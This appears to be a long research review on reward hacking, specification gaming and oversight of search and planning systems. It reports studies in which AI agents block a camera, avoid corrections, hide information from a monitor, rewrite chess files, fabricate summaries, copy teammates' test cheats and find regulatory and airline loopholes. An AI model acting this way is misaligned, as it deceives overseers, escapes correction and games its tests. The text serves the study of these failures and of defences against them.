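An agent that maximizes its received score switches on rewards for both rocks and diamonds and collects both. An agent that uses the present rule, and expects its later self to follow the later rule, avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. It does not tamper with the rule, but it keeps the user from correcting a mistake in it. An agent that uses the present rule and plans as if that rule would govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes by, receives the correction and collects diamonds. Present-objective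 planning is therefore compatible with correction only if the planner ignores how a correction would change its later choices.

The result rests on three assumptions, and each can fail for the box-clearing robot.

1. The rule must not affect the world except through the robot's actions. Suppose the owner switches the robot off for the day once the laptop shows eight points. A robot that values ten cleared boxes under the present rule could then gain by lowering the points per box, because it would have time to clear the last two.
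2. The rule must not carry information about what will happen next. If the owner's corrections reveal which room the boxes will arrive in, the robot may gain by provoking a correction. Only planners that take later rule changes into account need this assumption.
3. The rule must value the state of the room and not the state of the rule. A clause that awarded a point for keeping the scoring software unchanged would give the robot a reason to resist updates.

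Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully meet these conditions. They also do not settle how to write a good rule.

Both planners would still block the camera (last row of the table). Blocking it leaves the scoring rule unchanged but feeds it false information. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and one of their solutions is to score what the planner believes about the room instead of what the camera shows. A planner that predicts a blocked picture with ten boxes still behind the arm would then score nothing. This requires a scoring rule that can read the planner's beliefs correctly, which is hard when those beliefs are 128 unlabelled numbers, as in Pandya's world model.

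*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the present-objective idea to reinforcement learning agents. Whenever a reward differs from what the agent expected, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores that behavior with the agent's present estimate of reward. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience.

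Opryshko and colleagues tested the check in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. Agents without the check gamed the reward, while agents with it did about as well as agents trained on the true objective. They also prove that if the current estimate is never off by more than ε, the check rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε. But the estimate has to start from data without exploits. In the grid worlds, the researchers got this data by removing the exploit from the environment, which an engineer can do only after finding it. For the robots, data from random movements was enough, since these movements rarely triggered the exploit.

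In one grid world, stepping on a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato, an effect similar to blocking a camera. The researchers gave the check a world model that the illusion did not affect there, so the result does not show that the method can handle false inputs on its own.

### Tricks that take several steps

The agent has to edit the laptop, which earns nothing by itself, and then clear boxes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking because at least two steps are necessary for the high score and no single step is enough.

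Their example is close to the box-clearing task. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole. The second box earns as many points as 100 moves lose, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves, so blocking the camera increases the agent's score whenever it can then get both boxes in.

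Suppose the trick takes 12 particular moves, each in one of four directions. A random sequence of 12 moves would match it about once in 17 million attempts. As with the CloudCast exploit, completing half the sequence scores nothing, so a search is unlikely to find the trick unless its generator already encodes what cameras are for. A planner that looks 12 moves ahead adds up the score for the whole sequence and finds that it is the highest.

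Ordinary reinforcement learning has some of the same foresight. It trains the agent to choose each action for the sum of all the rewards that follow:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops every later reward. It trains the agent to maximize only

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take useful first steps, but only those whose value the overseer can see in advance. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward and no approval, so training doesn't reinforce it, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick.

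Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The reward checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called the standard sorting function. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, thorough tests.
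- A language model summarized loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them from the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With one point for a match and minus one for a miss, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent beat this limit by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, which a monitor did not detect. The MONA agent scored about 0.4.
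- In the camera task, ordinary training produced agents that blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. For MONA the figures were 0% and 99.9%, according to Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, who recovered them from the published data.

The 99.9% figure depends on unusually good approval, which Farquhar and colleagues calculated from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When they added noise to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task at all, and those that looked furthest ahead blocked the camera.

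Heath replaced the perfect approval with a classifier trained on examples. In the best run, the agent did not block the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. It is too early to tell whether longer training would bring back the skill, the camera-blocking or both.

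Approval must also be based on judgement rather than results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a second, fixed model make the decision from each summary and used the outcome as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the second model responded to that tone.

MONA does not prevent tricks that take one step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. For that reason they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could usually detect and correct.

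### Turner's case against maximizing evaluations

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner raised a broader objection to the many proposals for safe AI that pair an actor, which produces plans, with a grader, which rates them. These proposals build the actor to find the plan with the highest rating. Turner argues that such an actor is aligned with the ratings rather than with what they are supposed to measure, so it searches for any plan that would fool the grader into giving an extremely high rating.

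Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as hard work. If he cares about her rating, he gains by finding ways to impress her without working. Applying the present rule to predicted futures does not prevent this, because he already does that, using his model of his mother as the rule. He does not need to tamper with anything. Turner estimated about a 95% chance that we will fail to build a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and recommended giving up on designs that need one.

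Critics replied that every planner has to compare its plans somehow. One argued that when an AI has no behaviour to imitate and cannot practise safely, it must optimize some learned estimate of what is good, and that estimate will have errors whatever we call it. Another accepted the difference between wanting diamonds and wanting to believe that one has diamonds, but denied that an agent that rates its plans would usually want the second. A third imagined the hard-working child reading about the brain and asking a friend to operate on him to improve his concentration. The child cares about the right thing but dies because he wrongly predicts that the operation will work.

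Turner conceded that such an agent can make terrible mistakes but argued that it does not go looking for them. Someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best is planning without searching for the highest possible rating.

The drawer experiments support part of each position. Bakshi and Bose's planner only compared 256 variations of a sensible plan, and that was enough to keep the drawer shut. The planner had no representation of its scorer and no aim of fooling it, so an agent's motives can't be the whole explanation. But the damage grew as the search got stronger, which fits Turner's advice not to look for the highest-rated plan.

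### Reasoning models that game their tasks

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. In some of those steps, they predict what a grader will accept, so they resemble the planner that predicts the score it will receive. In a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, reasoning models had to beat a strong chess program, and some rewrote the file that stored the position instead of outplaying the program.

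In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) considered a single chess setting too narrow, so they built eight other settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a model had to summarize several articles, but one article's file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article. In another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending that its user switch to a different assistant.

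Every model in the study gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so these rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

The study gives better evidence about causes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first one further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect skill, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

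Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed more at the high setting than at the low one, but for three the margins of error overlapped. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning. More reasoning therefore does not reliably lead to more gaming, and it can also give a model time to reconsider.

In a sales task, the models could reach a quota by recording invalid sales. Telling them to avoid this exploit reduced gaming to almost nothing. Similar instructions helped much less in programming tasks with one faulty test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in real use, because people would not know every exploit beforehand.

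## Systems that combine search and planning

Reasoning models come from many rounds of trial and selection. Some of them then predict what a grader will accept, so in their case a search has produced something like a planner. Search can also run inside a planner or a world model. Pandya's planner searches through 256 sequences before each move, and Ha and Schmidhuber's evolutionary search tested its controllers inside a world model. The problems that can arise in such a system depend on what it searches for and how much the searching part knows about the world.

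### Passive objects, programs and agents

Some searches look for passive objects, such as a proof or the positions of 26 circles. Others look for programs, which the evaluator has to run, or for agents, which respond to their environment.

| Candidate | Example | What it can affect during its test | When a bad one does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive object | A proof or a set of numbers | Only its own score | When somebody uses it |
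| Program | A sorting program | Anything it can reach on the computer | During the test or in use |
| Agent | A robot controller | Its surroundings, over many steps | During the test or in use, depending on what it encounters |

A program can do damage while the evaluator is still scoring it, whereas a list of circle positions that gets past a faulty check does nothing until somebody uses it. One program deleted the answer files that its whole generation depended on, and the CloudCast programs searched the call stack for the function that was scoring them. An agent can also behave differently in different situations, as the digital organisms did when they copied themselves slowly during the test and quickly afterwards.

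A single search can involve both passive data and programs that run. AlphaEvolve found its circle arrangement, a list of positions, by running candidate programs. Its users could safely read the list but still had good reason to run the programs on an isolated computer.

### Bostrom's warning about search

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work as a tool rather than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person. On this view, passive outputs limit harm because a bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it, and that person can examine it first.

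The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a powerful enough search could be dangerous even if nobody had built an agent. The search may return a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way its user never intended. Bostrom illustrated this with evolved circuits, including one that was supposed to be an oscillator but turned out to be a radio. The search process could also be dangerous, because a sophisticated search has to plan how to look for an answer, and the best plan might begin with acquiring more computers and preventing people from interrupting it.

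Small versions of the first danger are common because it needs only strong selection and a flawed criterion. The second needs a search process that can represent the world outside its problem. Random changes to circle positions will never produce a plan to take over a data centre. A language model that chooses its own approach to a problem and can use the internet while it works could more plausibly produce one.

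Karnofsky's argument is strongest when people can check the output without trusting the system that produced it, as with a proof in Lean. It is weaker for a business plan or a drug design, which can look sensible to an expert and still fail in practice.

### How AlphaZero's planner trains itself

AlphaZero combines the two methods in an unusually orderly way. The network that guides its tree search supplies a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the game's result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that starts from a random network:

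1. At each position, the tree search returns π, a new set of move probabilities based on how often it visited each move.
2. The system plays both sides of a game, choosing every move from π.
3. The rules of the game determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖². The first term brings v closer to the real result, and the second brings p closer to the search's probabilities. The third keeps the parameters small.
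5. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move works well and spends 60% of its visits on it. Training then raises the network's probability towards 60%. The next search explores the move sooner and has more time to examine the positions that follow. Planning improves the policy, which in turn improves the next round of planning.

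After this training, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, added a layer of search-and-select around its planner, with whole planners as the candidates. Each newly trained planner played against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won 55% of the games. AlphaZero dropped this contest and continually updated a single network.

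The loop has two protections against exploitation. Its world model is the exact rules of the game, and those rules, which the network cannot change, also determine the final score. If the network overrates a position, it will tend to lose games from there, and training will lower the estimate. But this corrects estimates only for positions that come up in play. In a similar loop with a learned world model or a flawed score, each round could train the network to repeat the planner's mistakes.

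### How training can produce an inner planner

DeepMind's engineers wrote AlphaZero's tree search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered whether training could produce a planner that nobody wrote. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

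If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". Each has its own objective:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

In the first part, training selects the parameters θ whose policy π_θ earns the highest expected training score, O_base. In the second, the network selects its policy to do well on its own objective, O_mesa. Training scores only the resulting behaviour, so it can select a network with a different objective if that objective leads to the same behaviour.

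Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp during training, and that the score depends on the lamp. A network whose goal is to light the lamp will behave the same as one whose goal is to press the button. If the wire between the button and the lamp later breaks, the network whose goal is to press the button will keep pressing it.

An inner planner may also behave well only because its world model is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans because its world model predicts that cleaning destroys dirt. If it learns that the dirt moves elsewhere, it will stop cleaning. A more accurate world model makes this robot's behaviour worse, whereas it would have fixed the missed grasps in the box-clearing task.

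The same paper contains a simple model of when training would favour an inner planner. Suppose there are N tasks, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can apply a total amount of optimization P, measured by how many times it halves the set of possible policies. Building an inner planner that applies x to each task uses up f(x) of that total. The optimization available for each task is then

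(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose training has a total optimization power P of 1,000, and using x of it to build a planner gives each task f(x) = x/10. With five tasks, training without a planner gives each task 200, while using all of P on a planner gives each task 100. With 100 tasks, each gets 10 without a planner and still gets 100 with one. Varied tasks therefore favour a network that can work out what to do when it meets each one.

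Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. They suggest that building search into the system, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, may reduce the pressure to learn another search. Built-in search can also let engineers train the planner's objective directly, although that objective may still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

### Learned look-ahead in Sokoban

In 2019 there was no clear example of a network that had learned to plan in this way. The best evidence since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues had trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network played better when it had extra time before its first move.

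In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of this type. They trained probes on its internal activity to predict, for every square, whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. A second set of probes predicted the agent's own path. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the routes became more accurate as it waited.

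A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the long route as the planned one. After changes to the last of the network's three layers, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the levels that tested its own path and 80.6% of those that tested a box's path. Changes of similar size in random directions led it to take the long route in only 27.8% and 4.1% of these levels, so the plans did influence the agent's behavior.

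In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles, which suggests that it had learned to gain time for planning. But the researchers found no sign that the network compared the values of alternative plans, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it was not performing a search.

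A year later, part of the same team worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that the network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. If two routes remain for the same box, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

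Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimizer and argue that its inner objective differs from its training score. In training, each move lowered the score by 0.1 points, but the signals that represent routes do not measure length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route tends to connect first. The researchers used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two routes.

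The evidence that the network looks ahead is strong, but the evidence that it has an aim of its own is weaker because it depends on treating the strength of a signal as a judgement of value. The difference between that aim and the training score is also harmless here, since the agent still tries to solve the puzzle.

### Does training favour inner search?

Sokoban may be unusually favourable to planning. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, disputes the idea that training favours planners because they are a compact way to describe complicated behaviour. A short program can be very slow. One of the shortest sorting programs, for example, shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and any it uses to compare options is unavailable for running a good policy directly. The post therefore predicts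 that most networks will learn large collections of rules of thumb. It makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as random mazes, and Sokoban fits that exception well.

Commenters replied that a network could combine the two, using rules of thumb to reduce the computation its search needs. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as search. The post counts a process as search if it evaluates many candidates before choosing, while one critic included any general method that takes an objective and returns a plan, even if it evaluates very few. The Sokoban network meets the critic's definition only within its own puzzle, and it meets the post's only to a small degree, since it develops a few partial routes at once.

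The post also suggests that, contrary to the usual ranking, an AI tool that writes programs could be more dangerous than an agent trained end to end, because the tool would write programs the way human programmers like to, using explicit search with simple objectives. This is speculative, but it fits the difference between passive and active candidates, since a program is passive text until someone runs it and may then turn out to be a planner.

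The behavioral selection model predicts which motives would survive training, without examining how a network computes its actions. Training strengthens whatever led to rewarded behaviour. Three coding agents, for example, could all pass their tests for different reasons. One wants the reward. Another has an unrelated long-term goal and passes the tests so that its developers will deploy it. The third has a collection of narrow habits that happen to work. If they behave identically, they earn the same reward, so reward alone does not determine which motives training produces. That depends on other influences, such as which motive is simplest, which takes the least time to compute, and what the network learned from human text beforehand.

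An agent that shares its developers' goals is at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed. For example, if a test contains a mistake, an agent that passes it anyway gets more reward than one that reports the mistake. But an agent may never try the higher-reward behaviour during training, so this disadvantage does not determine what it will become.

### Loopholes found by evolution and by reinforcement learning

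*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same flawed rules. The researchers built 72 simulated settings, each with regulations and a scoring system. For 32 of them, they took real regulations with loopholes that the authorities later closed, and removed the later amendments. Another 20 were invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those institutions into fictional worlds.

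A language model read the rules and wrote a strategy for scoring as many points as possible, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model acted as the simulator, translating the strategy into actions and calculating the score. Four search methods were compared, and each could test up to 60 strategies per setting. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model after each round. Evolutionary prompting left the model unchanged and had it combine and alter high-scoring strategies. Best-of-N generated all its strategies independently. Repeated prompting showed the unchanged model a growing list of rules against earlier exploits.

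The first three columns of figures show the average share of known loopholes that each method found. The last column shows how many of each method's strategies in the real-regulation settings matched a known loophole.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented institutions | Fictional worlds | Matching strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% | 90.85% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% | 78.73% |
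| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% | 79.32% |

Reinforcement learning had a clear lead only on the real regulations, where independent sampling from the unchanged model still found more than half of the loopholes. These loopholes were already public, so some may have appeared in the model's training text. In the fictional worlds, reinforcement learning did worse than both evolutionary prompting and independent sampling.

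Training on the real regulations did carry over to other settings, though. The best model trained on them beat models trained directly on the invented and fictional settings by more than 15 percentage points, apparently because practice with one set of rules made it better at exploiting others.

Liu and colleagues used direct requests only to measure refusals. The model often refused when they asked it to "hack this system and find a loophole", but almost never when they asked it to maximize points, even though it produced the same kind of strategy. In one setting, the model earned points for saving money on air travel. Its strategy included booking a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and leaving at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off the booking. The strategy matched nine of the ten loopholes that airlines had closed.

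All these strategies were passive text, and nobody carried them out. They would cause harm only if people followed them, but a traveller who wants a cheap ticket has little reason to reject a strategy for getting one. Passive output gives the least protection when the exploit benefits the reader and harms someone else.

All four methods used a language model to write plans about future actions, and each selected by scores, learned from scores, or sampled freely from the model's existing knowledge. The comparison therefore does not test search against planning. The trained model is also not a clear example of model-based planning, because it never received the simulator's list of actions or the rules for their effects, and it wrote each strategy without visibly predicting and comparing the scores of several.

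Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict those scores. They showed it 441 pairs of plans, each in both orders, and asked which plan the simulator would prefer. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the better plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it mostly favoured whichever plan it read first. A planner that could reliably predict its score would have done much better, so training seems to have strengthened strategies that happened to score well, as in an ordinary search, while the model's general knowledge supplied the plausible ideas.

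### When agents copy each other's exploits

Candidates in an evolutionary search usually inherit an exploit because the system puts it in the next prompt, while agents that share their work can choose to copy one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this kind of copying in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

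Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. In many experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. The figures below are for gpt-5.6-luna and come from several experiments.

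| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that passing code is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label had such a large effect. The record also shows agents how to pass a test that correct code fails, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats too. The experiments support both explanations. They also show a weakness in the team's standard of accepting whatever passes a test, since the faulty test accepted the cheat.

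The results varied greatly between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These differences may depend on the setting, because Hu and colleagues found in another 2026 study that Claude Opus 4.7 copied exploits far more often than GPT-5.5.

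A warning from an honest teammate worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After reading the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. One planted agent always cheated, and none of the work was labelled. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall rate after three rounds was 12%.

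How long the cheating lasted depended on what context the agents kept. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

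## Overseeing search-and-select systems

People can check a search at five points, from the specification they write to the result they accept. Early checks can prevent a wasted run, but some problems appear only after the search has started.

| Point of checking | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Missing requirements | Requirements that nobody thinks of until a candidate violates them | Expert time before the run |
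| Evaluator | Loopholes that people know to test for | New loopholes | Short trial runs |
| Sampled candidates | Common exploits | Rare exploits, and ones that look like ordinary code | Reading time |
| Lineage | The edit that caused a jump in the score | Faults that every candidate shares | Storing and comparing versions |
| Accepted result | Failures on new tests, or an invalid proof | Behaviour outside the tests, or a proof of the wrong theorem | Seconds for a list of numbers, far more for a large program |

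### Eleven mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* gives the most detailed account of how people do this in practice. Google DeepMind researchers gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems, and the researchers studied their messages, interviews and experiment records.

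An AI assistant drafted the problem description, the starting program and the evaluator from a short request, and the mathematicians corrected the draft. Much of the work went into the specification. One participant wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces) as possible, but the evaluator gave no credit for near-successes and the search made little progress. Credit for cutting most of the edges would have guided the search, but the participant warned that the 99% case is "very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit with a high penalty for missed edges. A reviewer who didn't know the mathematics would probably have missed the problem with rewarding near-successes.

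Before launching a run, the mathematicians could test the starting program and evaluator in an isolated environment and inspect the scores and pictures. An AI critique agent also scanned the setup for ways of cheating that AlphaEvolve's developers had seen before. The researchers report that it was effective at catching common loopholes, but new hacks still often appeared during runs. One program defined its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but an evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the program supplies.

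The study did not measure how often hacks occurred or compare runs with and without the critique agent, so the number of hacks the agent prevented is unknown. People can also test an evaluator by trying to cheat it. The owner of the box-clearing robot could cover the lens by hand and check the score. This would take a minute, but it would only test a trick the owner had already thought of.

The mathematicians checked each run several times on the first day and then daily or less often. A flat line on the charts meant something had broken. Tiny improvements in the score could be luck or rounding errors, while larger ones suggested a new strategy. The programs often had more than 1,000 lines, so the mathematicians mostly looked at what the programs had constructed, such as a set of points, and at pictures of it. They also used the tree of program versions and short AI summaries, which were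 vague but helped them decide which programs to examine more closely.

The participants found hacks by comparing these signals with what they expected from the mathematics. One participant reported that runs that seemed to be going well often relied on hacks. Participants usually responded by changing the setup and starting again. They had no strict limits on computing, and a team that pays for every run might not be able to afford as many restarts.

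### Vesper's inspector

A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, so people can read only a few. If 8% of the programs are hacks, someone who reads 30 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one. If one program in 1,000 is a hack, the chance falls to 3%, yet a single hack can come to dominate the search. Reading the highest-scoring programs is a better use of time, because a hack that dominates the search will be among them.

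In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) instead had an AI agent inspect every program that passed the evaluator. Their system, Vesper, removes any program the agent flags as a hack from the pool of possible parents. They tested it on fitting 26 circles into a square, a problem on which AlphaEvolve had reached a total radius of 2.635.

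Without the inspector, the stronger of two program-writing models reached scores above 10 billion. These scores are impossible because the circles' areas cannot add up to more than the square's area of 1, which limits the total radius to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore excluded scores above 3 when they reported the best result of the uninspected runs. The table shows the best score from two runs in each setting.

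| Model writing the programs | Agents could read records of earlier attempts | Programs flagged as hacks | Best score with inspector | Best score without inspector, ignoring scores above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

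Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the inspector improved results for the stronger model, but their figures support this only if the impossible scores count. Without those scores, the inspected runs tied the uninspected runs in one setting and did worse in the other three. Inspection also used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. A one-line rule did as well as the inspector on this task because an upper limit on the score is easy to calculate. The rule would not catch a hack that scored 2.64, and many tasks have no known limit.

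The inspector was the cheaper model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, so it may have missed hacks or removed legitimate programs.

An inspector that decides which programs can become parents is part of the evaluator, so the search also selects for programs that get past it. In the setting with the highest rate, the inspector flagged an average of 92 programs per run. If a run produced 92 hacks and the inspector had an independent 99% chance of catching each one, there would still be a 60% chance that at least one got through. Its descendants would probably inherit both the hack and whatever made it look legitimate. Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to get past a test in the same way.

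As a precaution, a second reviewer can examine a sample of the accepted programs and report only to people, so that its judgements do not affect which programs reproduce. That reviewer should preferably not be a similar AI model, because similar models can share blind spots. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several independent AI reviews missed gaps in two of its arguments. The gaps emerged a day after GPT-5.6-Sol began translating the paper into Lean, and the model then repaired them.

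### Tracing the lineage

A search's records show which earlier program each new one was made from, so people can find the edit that caused a jump in the score. In the cache experiment, the researchers used these records to recover the legitimate program that an exploit had displaced. Tracing the winning program's history may not take long, since it is often only a few edits from the starting program.

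The lineage is less useful when the fault is outside the programs. For example, the deleted answer files also benefited programs with nothing suspicious in their ancestry. Vesper's agents record what they tried and why they think it raised the score, but these explanations also have limits because an agent that writes a hack also writes its description.

The changes people make to their experiments also need a record. AlphaEvolve's users made dozens of slightly different versions and had trouble telling them apart, and one user asked for a tree of the modifications. Without such a record, a user could mistake the effect of a looser specification for progress by the search.

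### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proof is the strongest check on an accepted result, because people do not have to read the proof or trust the system that found it. But they still have to trust Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, which can have faults. Lean (2026) released a fix in July for a bug that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted, which is a reason to run a second, independently written checker.

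People still have to check the theorem's statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although it would reject any proof of it.

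An expert can spot that error in two lines of code, but other statements depend on thousands of lines. The meaning of the Lean theorem for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

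The theorem proved in Lean may also be narrower than the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the Lean files do not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that they did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

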